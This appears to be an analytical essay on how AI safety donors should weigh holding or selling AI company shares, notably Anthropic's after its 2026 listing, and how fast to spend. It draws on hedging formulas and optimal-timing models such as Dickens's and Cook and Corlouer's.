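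The November fall spread further. On November 3, US voters backed candidates and ballot measures that would restrict new data centers. Two days later, investors decided that the AI boom might slow down (Oreskovic, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, 2026). The chip index closed down 12.25% that day (International Business Times, *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout*, 2026), and the S&P 500 fell by 4.4% (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months as data centre backlash*, 2026).

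The July fall should worry a mission hedger more than the November one. In November, shares fell on news that AI might advance more slowly. UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the US data-center capacity expected to open in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). If the build-out slows, a safety funder has less money but more time, which is the trade a hedger accepts. In July, investors worried partly about competition and about cheap open models that need less computing power. Such models can push AI shares down without making AI any safer, as happened after the release of DeepSeek R1.

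November's losses also support Todd's 2024 warning that other investments would probably fall along with AI stocks. A fund tracking the S&P 500 lost about a third as much as the chip index, partly because it owns many technology companies. A funder that wants more protection needs assets with little connection to AI. On December 2, for example, chipmakers fell while health care shares rose 1.7%, according to Xinhua.

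Anthropic's first two weeks as a listed company were just as rough, and the stock's moves had little to do with the rest of the market. It opened at $111.50 on November 19 (CNA, *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, 2026). It closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, even though US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). By November 24 it had fallen to $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). It then rose by almost half, to a record close on December 3. A gift of a fixed number of shares, promised on the first morning, would have lost more than a quarter of its value in four trading days, then recovered all of it by December 3.

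Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, argued in 2026 that many of them should diversify their wealth and take more risk with their grants. He says they hold their money in one volatile stock and give it only to charities with the strongest evidence. He accepts that diversifying may mean less money in total if the stock keeps rising. When Anthropic staff could sell some shares in April, they offered fewer than buyers wanted, and those who held on have done well so far.

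Lewars also advises donors to work out how much they can securely commit for two years, because starting an organization and then failing to renew its funding can be worse than never starting it. A funder that grants 10% of its capital a year would need to sell about 20% of its shares to cover two years of grants with safe assets, even if it were certain that the rest would do well.

### Whether owning the shares does harm

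Some people would sell AI shares even if holding them made financial sense. One of Todd's readers compared safety donors who own AI companies to climate donors who own oil companies.

A funder who buys listed shares from another investor gives the company almost nothing. The purchase may raise the share price slightly, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money or pay staff in stock. *When to diversify?* cites an estimate that each dollar invested in an average US listed company makes the company about 3 cents larger, with a smaller effect for the biggest companies. By that estimate, buying $100 million of shares would make a company at most about $3 million larger. Large technology companies, in comparison, will probably spend more than $1 trillion on data centers and other equipment in 2027, according to an analyst quoted by Oreskovic.

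Selling listed shares does correspondingly little to slow AI down. The effect could be larger for Anthropic's founders, who have pledged shares worth about $162 billion at the early December price. If the estimate held at that scale, selling them all would shrink the company by about $5 billion, or 0.2% of its value.

The reply is weaker when the funder buys new shares in a private funding round, because the money goes directly to the company. It may also be weaker for some alternatives to Anthropic stock. One of Stein-Perlman's readers thought that investing in Situational Awareness would probably speed up chip development and be worse for the world than keeping Anthropic shares.

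The conflict of interest is more serious. A funder whose budget depends on AI stocks has a motive to believe that AI is safe enough to continue, that there is still time for the shares to rise, and that a pause is impractical. Putting the shares in a charitable account removes the personal profit, but the funder may still want a billion dollars to give away.

Grantees and grantmakers face similar pressures. They might criticize Anthropic gently and OpenAI harshly, or avoid recommending groups that campaign for a pause because their largest clients would object. Even if they do neither, critics could dismiss them as a lobby for Anthropic's shareholders. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what happens when an AI company's staff become the main funders of the organizations meant to oversee it.

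One Anthropic employee replied in an online discussion that their own shares add very little to this bias. Other staff own far more stock and plan to give to similar causes, so the employee would want the company to succeed for charitable reasons even without owning any shares. The employee also hadn't noticed the shares affecting the advice they gave inside the company, but this is weak evidence because people are poor judges of their own biases. The first argument is more convincing, though it means that colleagues' shares can bias a person as well as their own.

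Selling solves only part of the problem. A foundation that has sold its Anthropic shares no longer loses money when a grantee's campaign hurts the company, and its grantees no longer depend on next year's share price. But the money still came from Anthropic, and the foundation's staff may still have friends there. Swapping the shares for those of other AI companies removes the financial reason to favor Anthropic over its rivals but keeps the financial reason to oppose a pause. That may be acceptable for a funder of technical research. A funder that supports campaigns to regulate or stop AI companies has a much stronger reason to move out of AI shares entirely.

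### Leaving one company or leaving the industry

Todd opposed exiting AI shares because AI might transform the economy. If AI companies grew from 5% of a stock index to 50%, he reasoned, they would beat the index by a factor of ten, and a funder who held only the index would miss 90% of the possible gain. He put about half of his own stock investments into AI companies.

The factor of ten is AI companies' final share of the index, 50%, divided by their starting share, 5%. Ignoring dividends and new share issues, this ratio gives how much a group of companies beats the index. But 5% was already too low in 2024, when seven large technology companies, most of them AI developers or their suppliers, made up around 30% of the S&P 500. Starting from 30%, AI companies could beat the index by a factor of 3.3 at most, even if they grew to make up all of it. A funder who moves from AI shares to a broad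 fund therefore gives up much less than Todd feared.

A formula shows how much a large funder should keep. Suppose it splits its money between AI shares and a broad market fund and can't borrow. The best fraction to keep in AI shares is approximately

$$x = \frac{(a+m)/\gamma - (c-\sigma_M^2)}{\sigma^2 - 2c + \sigma_M^2}$$

where a is the extra average return the funder expects over the market, m is the mission-correlated return, γ is risk aversion, σ and σ_M are the volatilities of the AI shares and the market, and c is the covariance between them. The formula leaves out other donors' holdings, and any fall in the price caused by the funder's own sales.

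In the table, the market has a volatility of 15%. The single company has a volatility of 60% and a correlation of 0.5 with the market, while the basket of AI shares has a volatility of 30% and a correlation of 0.7. The hedging benefit m is 1.35 points for both, which assumes that the basket has a correlation of 0.3 with AI progress and that progress has a volatility of 15%. The company's higher volatility does not increase its hedging benefit, because the additional swings come from events such as losing a customer to a rival.

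| Expected advantage over the market | One company, γ = 1 | One company, γ = 2 | AI basket, γ = 1 | AI basket, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| 3 points a year | 7% | 0% | 70% | 26% |
| 10 points a year | 31% | 12% | 100% | 96% |
| 20 points a year | 65% | 29% | 100% | 100% |

Even a very optimistic funder, which expects its company to beat the market by 10 percentage points a year, should sell between two thirds and seven eighths of its shares. With γ at 1, it should keep them all only if it expects the company to beat the market by about 30 points a year. A funder equally optimistic about AI companies in general could keep nearly all its money in a basket of them.

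The case for staying invested in the AI industry therefore depends mostly on expecting AI shares to beat the market. Hedging alone justifies a 9% holding in the basket if γ is 1 and no holding if γ is 2, although the market fund will also contain many AI shares. This fits with *When to diversify?*, which suggests that a safety donor with fairly low risk aversion might hold 20% in AI stocks.

These fractions depend heavily on the company's volatility. If volatility is 40% instead of 60%, a funder who expects a 10-point advantage should keep 87% of its money in the company if γ is 1, and 40% if γ is 2. Nobody can measure Anthropic's long-run volatility from a few weeks of trading, but a stock that loses a quarter of its value in four days and then gains almost half in six trading days probably has volatility well above 40% for now. Other donors' holdings reduce the fraction a funder should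 keep. If Anthropic stock makes up 30% of the money that other donors will spend on safety, even a small donor needs to expect it to beat other AI shares by about 8 points a year to justify putting the next dollar there.

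## Setting a yearly spending rate

A funder's spending rate is the share of its capital it grants each year. If its investments earned nothing, a fund that spent 3% a year would have about half its money left after 23 years, while one that spent 30% a year would have about a third left after three. Estimates of the best rate for AI safety range from zero to more than a third of capital a year, mostly because of different assumptions about when advanced AI will arrive and what money will be worth afterwards.

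### Patient philanthropy

The economist Philip Trammell developed the case for *patient philanthropy*, investing money now to give away more later, possibly centuries later. Most people care less about the distant future than about the present, so claims on the distant future are cheap. In an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to...*, he gave the example of a hundred-year lease, which costs about 90% as much as owning the land. A buyer can therefore have the land from year 100 onwards for about a tenth of its price. Shares offer a similar bargain, since US shares have returned over 7% a year for a century, enough to grow money roughly a thousandfold in a hundred years.

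In the standard model of saving, the best share of capital to spend each year is

$$s = \frac{\delta + (\gamma - 1)\,r}{\gamma}$$

where r is the return on investments and γ is risk aversion, as before. The discount rate, δ, measures how much less the funder values good done a year later, and includes the yearly risk that it loses the money. If γ is 1, the return drops out and the funder simply spends δ. Higher returns make waiting more rewarding, but they also make the funder richer, and the two effects cancel.

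Suppose two funds each start with $100 million and earn 5% a year. The first discounts the future at 4% a year and spends 4% of its assets annually, while the second uses 0.5% for both rates. The second fund's yearly grants overtake the first's after about 60 years and eventually become much larger.

Other donors make the patient fund's best strategy more extreme. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models funders who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest versions of the model, the patient funder spends nothing at first because the impatient one is paying for the early years, and the impatient funder spends nothing later. The impatient funder has an advantage because it moves first and leaves the patient funder to pay for the later years.

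The Patient Philanthropy Fund is trying this approach. It started in 2021 with $1 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn and a goal of $100 million, according to Inside Philanthropy (2021). Trammell, who helped develop the fund, expected it to do the most good after a sharp rise in need or a fall in funding.

Waiting can do less good than giving now, even if the investments do well. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* compares $10 billion given to health charities today with the same money invested at 7% for a century. The invested money would grow to $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life would cost $7.5 million instead of $5,500. That cost would have risen by about 7.5% a year, faster than the investment, so the delayed gift would save 36% fewer lives. The post also argues that poor people could invest the money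 themselves if they preferred to wait. Trammell replied that people discount their own futures and their descendants' welfare too heavily, so a philanthropist should be more patient than the recipients.

Whether to wait therefore depends on how fast the cost of doing good rises. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges that nobody has a simple model or measurement of this for existential risk. AI safety poses a special difficulty because the cost of useful research might rise slowly for some years and then become infinite.

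### Adding a possible arrival date for AI

Safety research is useful only if it comes before the systems it is meant to make safe. If advanced AI has the same chance h of arriving each year, the funder should add h to its discount rate. A median wait of T years corresponds to h = 0.69/T. The table uses a 5% return and no other discounting.

| Median wait for advanced AI | Yearly chance | Best rate, γ = 0.7 | Best rate, γ = 1 | Best rate, γ = 2 |
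|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| 20 years | 3.5% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| 10 years | 6.9% | 7.8% | 6.9% | 6.0% |
| 5 years | 13.9% | 17.7% | 13.9% | 9.4% |
| 3 years | 23.1% | 30.9% | 23.1% | 14.1% |

The trustees of a patient fund could accept Trammell's whole argument and still spend 14% a year if they expected advanced AI in about five years.

Even the best schedule leaves a lot of money unspent. With γ at 1 and no investment returns, a funder that follows the table still has half its capital if AI arrives on the median date. It keeps that money in case AI comes late, because a field that had spent everything would have nothing for the extra years.

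With a five-year median and γ at 1, spending 3% a year instead of the right rate of 14% harms the funder's plans as much as losing 53% of its money. Spending half the right rate does as much harm as losing 18%, and spending double does as much as losing 26%.

This calculation treats each year's research as useful in itself. More realistic models have to account for how much research is enough, and two of them give very different results.

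### Dickens's model

Besides his model of hedging, Michael Dickens built a model of timing. All AI safety donors act as one funder.

1. Once a decade, for two centuries, the funder chooses how much to spend on research and invests the rest at a fixed return.
2. Advanced AI arrives at an unknown date. Humanity survives if the funder has bought enough research by then, and nobody knows how much is enough.
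3. If humanity survives, the funder spends whatever money is left on other good things. If humanity dies out, the money is worth nothing.

Leftover money has diminishing returns, so the funder maximizes

$$\sum_t P(\text{AI arrives in decade } t)\times P(\text{enough research by } t)\times \ln(\text{capital left})$$

If the median arrival date for AI is around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is a century away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. If AI is expected in only a decade, the funder spends 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AI hasn't arrived. Dickens noted that the rate never went above 5%, even on this short timeline.

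Dickens made only modest claims about these numbers. He built the model to check the intuition that funders should spend faster if timelines are shorter, and the results confirmed it.

The numbers also depend on the arbitrary choice of unit in which the model counts money. The model values extinction at zero, so this choice changes how much survival is worth. A leftover $1 billion is worth 20.7 if the unit is a dollar and 6.9 if it is a million dollars, while doubling the leftover adds 0.7 either way. Counting in dollars rather than millions of dollars therefore makes survival three times as valuable relative to having more money afterwards, which favors spending more on research.

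### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, count only the chance that advanced AI goes well. Their funder can buy two things. *Research* includes technical knowledge and skilled researchers. *Influence* is control over how companies develop AI, gained through personal connections or by passing policy, for example. If M is money, R research and I influence, and a dot means the change per year, then

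$$\dot M = rM - x_R - x_I$$

$$\dot R = x_R^{\,\eta_R} R^{\,\alpha_R} + \lambda_R R \qquad\qquad \dot I = x_I^{\,\eta_I} I^{\,\alpha_I}\, c(t) + \lambda_I I$$

The funder chooses x_R and x_I, its yearly spending on research and influence. The η's set how quickly returns diminish within a year. With η at 0.3, the value Cook and Corlouer chose for research, doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research. Spending $100 million in each of ten years therefore buys five times as much research as spending $1 billion in one year. The α's determine whether existing research makes further research cheaper, and likewise for influence.

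The λ's are negative because the stocks of influence and research both decay. Influence loses half its value in 2.8 years, and research in about 23. The last factor, c(t), falls as more groups compete to influence AI developers. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2% as much.

Research and influence combine into *preparedness*, S, and preparedness determines the chance of success, Q:

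$$S = \left[wR^k + (1-w)I^k\right]^{1/k} \qquad\qquad Q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l(S-S_0)}}$$

The weight on research, w, is 0.6. With k set to 0.3, research can only partly make up for missing influence. The curve for Q is S-shaped, and S₀ is the level at which success and failure are equally likely. In the middle case, the chance of success would be 10% if AI arrived immediately. From there, one more unit of preparedness adds about 1.4 percentage points. It adds 3.8 points when the chance of success is 50%, and almost nothing when success is nearly certain.

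Finally, the model averages the chance of success over all possible arrival dates, with p(t) as the probability density for year t and d as a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes:

$$U = \int_0^\infty Q(t)\,p(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt$$

Finding the best schedule is a problem in *optimal control*, the mathematics of choosing a path over time. A dollar spent now raises preparedness for every later arrival date but leaves less money to grow. Optimal control turns this trade-off into a set of differential equations, which a computer solves numerically from the funder's starting position. The equations have no exact solution, and the numerical search sometimes settles on a schedule that is not the best one.

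These are the average yearly spending rates for 2022–2030.

| Median arrival of advanced AI | Safety is easy | Medium | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

(The text is inconsistent about the last column. It gives the 2050 figure as 5%, 6.5% and 9% in different places.)

If safety is harder, the spending rate should be higher when AI is close and lower when it is far away. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. When safety is hard, spending adds little to the chance of success until the field has built up a lot of preparedness. A funder with decades to go can let its money grow until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but eight years is too short for that.

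The best schedule does 39% better than spending 4% a year forever with a 2030 median and medium difficulty, but only 1.6% better with a 2050 median and hard safety. Cook and Corlouer also compare it with spending only the endowment's growth, and find gains of 5–15% in most cases. Even spending only the growth would mean granting a fifth of the capital in the first year, because they assumed that safety money would grow by 20% a year at first, slowing to about 10% a year after a decade.

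### What changes the recommended rate

In Cook and Corlouer's model, slower growth in capital lowers the best spending rate, though that rate stays above the growth rate. Under the simple formula, slower growth raises the best spending rate when γ is below 1, as their assumption about diminishing returns implies it is. The S-shaped curve may again explain the difference, since a funder whose money grows quickly can reach the steep part sooner.

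The right spending rate depends partly on how quickly returns diminish as a year's budget grows. The funder should spend faster if doubling the budget buys almost twice as much research, and spread its grants over more years if doubling buys little more.

*Starting capital.* A richer field should spend a larger share of its money. Cook and Corlouer's model starts with $4 billion for AI risk, which gives a score, U, of 0.32. Starting with $40 billion raises U to 0.67, and starting with $400 million lowers it to 0.09. U is 0.22 with $2 billion and 0.39 with $6 billion. An even chance of $2 billion or $6 billion averages 0.30, slightly worse than a certain $4 billion, so this model also gives the field a mild reason to diversify.

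*Advance warning.* In some versions, funders learn from a "fire alarm" that AI is about to arrive. The score improves by 36% if they can spend 10% of the money in the last six months, and by 56% if they can spend 20% in the last year. Cook and Corlouer were surprised that this also raised the best spending rate before the alarm.

The results on warnings are the least reliable, because Trammell found an error in them. The model assumes that returns diminish faster after the alarm, with an η of 0.05 for research instead of 0.3. If money is counted in millions of dollars, $500 million produces 6.5 units of research before the alarm and 1.4 after it. If it is counted in billions, the same amount produces 0.81 units before and 0.97 after, so changing the units makes late spending look better than early spending. Cook replied that the error doesn't affect the main results, because they assume no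 spending after an alarm. Trammell thought the model was broadly on the right track but had mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable.

The model also leaves out safety research funded by others, and Cook and Corlouer expected this omission to be its biggest weakness. If AI companies would have done the same research anyway, a funder's early grants achieve less than they do in the model.

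### Why the two models disagree

The most important difference between the models is whether money still has value to the funder after advanced AI arrives. It does in Dickens's model but not in Cook and Corlouer's. In an earlier draft of Dickens's model, leftover money also had no value, and the funder spent a much larger share each decade and, under some conditions, spent everything.

The models also differ on how quickly money can become research. Dickens assumes that a funder can turn any amount of money into research instantly, so the funder loses little by waiting until AI is close. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a late rush is wasteful because each extra dollar spent in the same year achieves less, and influence becomes more expensive over time. Their assumptions are closer to how research works, since a laboratory can't train a hundred researchers in a month.

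The disagreement shrinks in a simulation where Cook and Corlouer accounted for their uncertainty by drawing nearly every input from a range of plausible values. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best schedule with one change was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The simulation used few samples. It also allowed some spending after an alarm, and they expected higher rates without that spending. Still, for a funder with no firm view about timelines, the result is a rate near the top of Dickens's range.

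A funder whose money is only for AI safety should give more weight to Cook and Corlouer's model. Dickens's model suits a funder that would spend any leftover money on global health. It also suits a funder that agrees with MacAskill and Davidson that money will do the most good during the intelligence explosion, although MacAskill and Davidson expect that money to pay for work that still affects the outcome.

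### When returns depend on AI progress

Neither model fits an AI-exposed funder very well, because both treat investment returns as independent of AI progress. Dickens uses one fixed return. In Cook and Corlouer's equations, r and p(t) are separate inputs, so capital grows at the same pace whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2060. Their simulation lets returns vary at random but doesn't link them to the arrival date. An AI-exposed funder needs a more general framework like the one in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020), in which the interest rate, the discount rate and the cost of doing good can all move together.

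For example, under the simple formula, a funder with $100 million in AI shares, a γ of 1 and a median wait of ten years should grant 6.9%, or $6.9 million, this year. If a breakthrough doubles the shares' value and cuts the median wait to five years, the funder should grant 13.9% of $200 million, or about $28 million. If stalled progress halves the shares' value and lengthens the wait to twenty years, it should grant 3.5% of $50 million, or $1.7 million.

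Good news about AI progress thus raises both the capital and the best spending rate, so the budget varies sixteenfold between the two futures. Few grantees could cope with such a large difference. If the funder kept half its money in safe assets, the budget would vary only eightfold, from $2.6 million to $21 million.

Because share prices also move for reasons unrelated to AI timelines, a funder should change its spending rate only when its forecast for AI changes. If its shares double because of higher profits alone, it should keep the same rate, which would double its budget to $13.9 million.

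### Updating the inputs to 2026

Shorter timelines have the clearest effect. When Cook and Corlouer wrote, a median forecast of 2030 for advanced AI meant a wait of about eight years, so the top row of their table now applies to a funder who expects it around 2034. For a funder who still expects it in 2030, the wait has halved, and the simple formula's best rate rises from about 9% to 17%.

Forecasts of AI progress have also changed. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress much more accurately than he had, and that continued fast progress now seemed to him like the default.

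Cook and Corlouer's starting capital of $4 billion was soon out of date. They based it on total effective altruist wealth of $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. FTX filed for bankruptcy 18 days after their paper came out. The field may now be richer than they assumed, since even 2% of the giving intended by Anthropic, its founders and its staff would come to about $7 billion. In their model, more capital means a higher spending rate.

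Returns to research may also be diminishing more slowly. By early 2025, Coefficient Giving judged that technical safety work no longer lacked useful research directions and was mainly short of money and talent. But in the same letter, it warned that its total AI giving might not rise much in 2026, because experienced grantmakers were scarce and starting a new organization takes far more of their time than renewing a grant.

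Early grants can fix part of that shortage. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. MATS has grown from a first cohort of five fellows to several cohorts a year of around 100 people. Cook and Corlouer's second model separates this kind of spending from grants whose benefits fade quickly. If the median forecast for AI's arrival is 2030, the recommended rate is to use up 5–10% of the field's capacity each year on short-lived work. With later medians, it is no more than about 3%. A funder who wants to grant 15% a year might therefore put much of it into training and new organizations, as long as they will be useful before AI arrives.

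The main reason to spend more slowly is that AI systems may later be able to do the research. Cook and Corlouer assumed that doubling research spending after an alarm would produce only 3.5% more research. If money spent later could run thousands of trustworthy AI systems as researchers, that figure would be far too low, and saving more would make sense.

For a funder that cares only about safety and expects advanced AI in about five years, spending 10% to 20% a year seems defensible. The 35% rate in Cook and Corlouer's table relies too heavily on numbers that Trammell considered unreliable. A 3% rate would make sense only with much longer timelines or a strong belief in AI labor.

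### What large funders spend now

In 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated that the AI risk community spent at most 3% of its capital a year. Coefficient Giving has increased its giving since then. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, and is on track for $2 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web.

Calculating a spending rate requires a figure for Good Ventures' total assets. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) puts them roughly 50% higher than at the end of 2023 but gives no total. If Good Ventures supplies $1.8 billion of the 2026 grants, its spending rate is 18% on assets of $10 billion, 9% on $20 billion and 4.5% on $40 billion.

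About half of the 2026 money goes to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) called that allocation a "one-off surge". Four months later, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced new commitments that bring the three-year total to $4.5 billion.

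Shorter AI timelines were a secondary reason for the surge, but the argument differs from the one for safety. Coefficient Giving expects that advanced AI, if it goes well, could make the world so rich that global health would need less charity. That is a reason to spend a fixed global health budget sooner.

Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants are much smaller but have grown faster, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If it made no other safety grants and wanted to spend 15% of its safety capital a year, $157 million would be the right amount for a pool of about $1 billion.

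The OpenAI Foundation is much further from these rates. It has committed $25 billion to philanthropy without saying over what period, and it gave $7.6 million in 2024 (Almeida, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Just Pledged $1 Billion in Grants*). In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year, some of it to help people whose jobs AI threatens (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). It has also hired someone to lead work on preventing disease with AI, so safety will get only part of the money.

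That $1 billion is 4% of the $25 billion commitment, but only about 0.3% of the Foundation's wealth if it still owns 26% of OpenAI and the company reaches its $1.25 trillion target valuation. The Foundation can't easily sell shares in a private company, and Beaty reports that it is still building up its capacity to make grants, so the rate will probably rise. If it stayed at $1 billion a year, the commitment would take 25 years to spend. If the median estimate for the arrival of advanced AI is five years from now, there would be an 82% chance that it arrived before the Foundation had granted half the money.

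By the logic of Trammell's model, a small funder should spend faster when large funders spend too slowly. Suppose safety donors together have $10 billion and ought to grant 15% of it this year, or $1.5 billion. If the large funders hold $9.8 billion and grant 5%, they supply only $490 million. A funder with the remaining $200 million should then grant all of it now, rather than 15%, and leave later years to the large funders, provided that it can find good projects and that the others don't cut their grants in response.

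## Deciding whether to bring grants forward while AI valuations are high

The possibility that prices will fall is a reason to sell shares now, and the claim that early grants do more good is a separate reason to make grants now. A funder can accept either without the other. A small funder that decides to grant everything at once does have to sell its shares first, and Anthropic's were at a record price in early December 2026. People who favor *front-loading*, which means making grants earlier than an even schedule would, sometimes treat that price as part of their case.

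### Selling and granting are separate decisions

Let P₀ be today's share price and v₀ the good that a dollar of grants does today. P₁ and v₁ are the same quantities a year from now. Selling a share and granting the money today does more expected good than waiting a year if

$$P_0\,v_0 > E[P_1\,v_1]$$

The claim that prices may fall is a market forecast about P₁. A funder that makes it must think it knows something the buyers of its shares don't. When Jeff Kaufman wrote about Anthropic's future donors in December 2025, one reader put a 95% chance on AI being a bubble but had no idea when it would burst. Another replied that even the best economists are terrible at predicting bubbles. A funder that expects a fall has a reason to sell, but it could keep the proceeds in short-term government bonds and grant them years later.

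The claim that early grants do more good is about v₁, and it can be true even if share prices rise. Suppose the shares double in price over the next year, but a dollar then does only 40% as much good as a dollar today. A share sold next year would do 80% as much good as a share sold now, so the funder should grant now even if it is certain that the price will double.

The two quantities are connected. Because other safety donors own the same shares, v₁ tends to fall when the price rises.

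### Granting before other donors' money arrives

In autumn 2025, a group of AI safety advocates urged shareholders in AI companies to sell most of the shares they had set aside for safety and donate the money. The group estimated that safety donors owned tens of billions of dollars but spent only hundreds of millions a year, largely because much of the wealth was in shares that couldn't yet be sold. It expected that once donors could sell, spending would jump and the best projects would no longer need the money. The group thought its advice held even if the shares grew much faster than the market. It acknowledged that it had made a one-sided case because its readers already knew the arguments for waiting.

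Kaufman made a similar argument with numbers. Suppose a donor has $200,000 for a charity that will get $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. The donor can give it all now or keep half for next year. The second $100,000 would add 9% to this year's budget but only 1% to next year's.

If the good done grows with the logarithm of each year's budget, that $100,000 would have to grow to about $909,000 within a year to do as much good as it would now. It has to grow by roughly the same factor as the charity's budget. If other donors were going to give only $2 million next year, $182,000 would be enough. The case for bringing grants forward therefore depends heavily on how much new money arrives and how soon.

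### Building organizations that later money can fund

An early grant can also make later grants more useful. Suppose a new research group can use $1 million in its first year, $2 million in its second, $4 million in its third and $8 million a year after that, and that advanced AI arrives in five years. If the group starts now, it does $23 million worth of work before then. If it starts a year later, it does $15 million worth. The delay loses a year of work at full size, eight times as much as the group does in its first year.

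Other donors would pay for most of that extra work, so the first grant is this valuable only if those donors would otherwise struggle to find good uses for their money. An advocate who works on AI safety policy and communications argued in 2026 that they would, because new foundations will be slow to start their own organizations and will begin by choosing from existing ones. The advocate thought small donors who act first would therefore determine what large donors can fund, but was less confident about the size of this effect than its direction.

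The 2025 group expected policy work to benefit most from an early start, because advisers need years to earn a politician's trust. It pointed out that the US Civil Rights Act of 1957 was weak but set precedents for the much stronger acts of 1964 and 1965. Once voters care a lot about AI, politicians may follow public opinion and campaign money may matter less, but politicians would still call the people who already have relationships in government.

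Elections also set deadlines. The 2026 advocate urged donors to give before the US midterms on November 3. Anthropic listed 16 days after the election. US law caps a donor's direct gifts to a political campaign at about $7,000, so a donor who waited for the listing can't make up for the missed election by giving ten times as much in 2028.

### When opponents own the same shares

Opponents of AI regulation include large technology companies and investors with large stakes in AI, so a boom enriches them as well as safety donors. The 2025 group estimated that safety advocates spent about $10 million a year to influence US policy. People in the AI industry had just announced plans to spend more than $100 million opposing regulation.

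A simple model of a political contest gives each side influence in proportion to its share of the spending. If safety advocates spend s and their opponents spend o, the advocates' share is

$$\frac{s}{s+o}$$

A donor who spends $10 million against opponents' $100 million accounts for 9% of the total spending. If AI shares quintuple and both sides spend five times as much, the donor still accounts for 9%. Each dollar then buys a fifth as much influence, so the donor gains nothing by having waited. Waiting would help only if the donor's money grew faster than its opponents' money.

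Opponents' budgets may not follow share prices this closely. The $100 million was tiny compared with what AI companies were worth, so willingness to spend probably limited it more than wealth did. A serious threat of regulation could raise opponents' spending tenfold even in a year when their shares fell. The model is a good reason to doubt that gains on AI shares will buy much more political influence. It is not a reason to bring forward grants for technical research, because nobody is paying to undo that work.

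### When the money was expected and when it came

The table compares forecasts of the new money with events so far.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Much more AI safety money within one to two years | Autumn 2025 | Anthropic listed after about 14 months, but most of the money is still in shares |
| Median listing date of June 2027 (Manifold, a prediction site) | December 2025 | Listed seven months earlier |
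| 67% chance of a listing in 2026 (Kalshi, a prediction market) | Spring 2026 | Listed on November 19 |
| Value of about $900 billion if listed at the end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price |
| Large-scale giving by staff three to nine months after listing | Spring 2026 | Would be February to August 2027 |

The last three forecasts come from a post by a donor adviser, who called the post low-effort and its estimates of staff giving wild guesses. The listing came sooner than the December forecast predicted and at a much higher value than the spring one predicted, but the giving has barely begun. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to the Associated Press. Canelakes reports that Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one employees give, which is a strong reason for them to follow through on their pledges.

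Predictions of donor interest have been too high before. One participant in the 2025 debate had expected far more interest from donors after hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a public statement on extinction risk in 2023, but it never really came.

The most widely quoted estimate of the wave comes from Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. The Associated Press reports that in May 2026 she calculated that the value of leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. If we again guess that AI safety's share is 2% or 20%, the field would gain $740 million or $7.4 billion a year. Added to the $300 million it now spends annually, that would multiply its budget by 3.5 or 26. Even at the lower figure, a dollar granted before the wave would be worth several granted after it.

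That assumes donors spend the money as it becomes available. The 2026 advocate expected them to be slow because new foundations first need staff and advisers. Slow spending would weaken part of the case for front-loading, since a field whose budget grows by only 30% a year would still have good projects to fund in 2028. Short timelines and elections would then be the main reasons to hurry.

### Whether donors will know more next year

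Some donors would rather wait because they expect to make better choices later. One reader of the 2025 argument had put much of their wealth in a donor-advised fund the year before, then decided that the best opportunities were political ones that such a fund can't support. They expected their judgment to improve again over the next year.

Another reader drew the opposite lesson, that the donor had postponed a decision instead of making one, and might have discovered the political opportunities sooner by trying to give the money away. Much of what the field learns also comes from watching funded projects succeed or fail, so if everybody waits, there is less to learn from. And since donors can always expect to know more next year, the argument for waiting would justify delaying until it is too late.

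A third reader illustrated the trade-off with numbers. Suppose $1 given to a donor's favorite project now does as much good as $1.70 given in a year. If the donor were certain to fund that project either way, waiting would be better only if the investment's expected return exceeded 70%. But a donor who waits can switch to a better project. The reader guessed that $1.70 committed to the favorite project was worth only $1.40 that the donor was free to spend on anything, so waiting is better if the expected return exceeds 40%.

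In general, if $1 now is worth D dollars next year for the same project, and a free dollar next year is worth F committed ones, then

$$\text{hurdle rate} = \frac{D}{F} - 1$$

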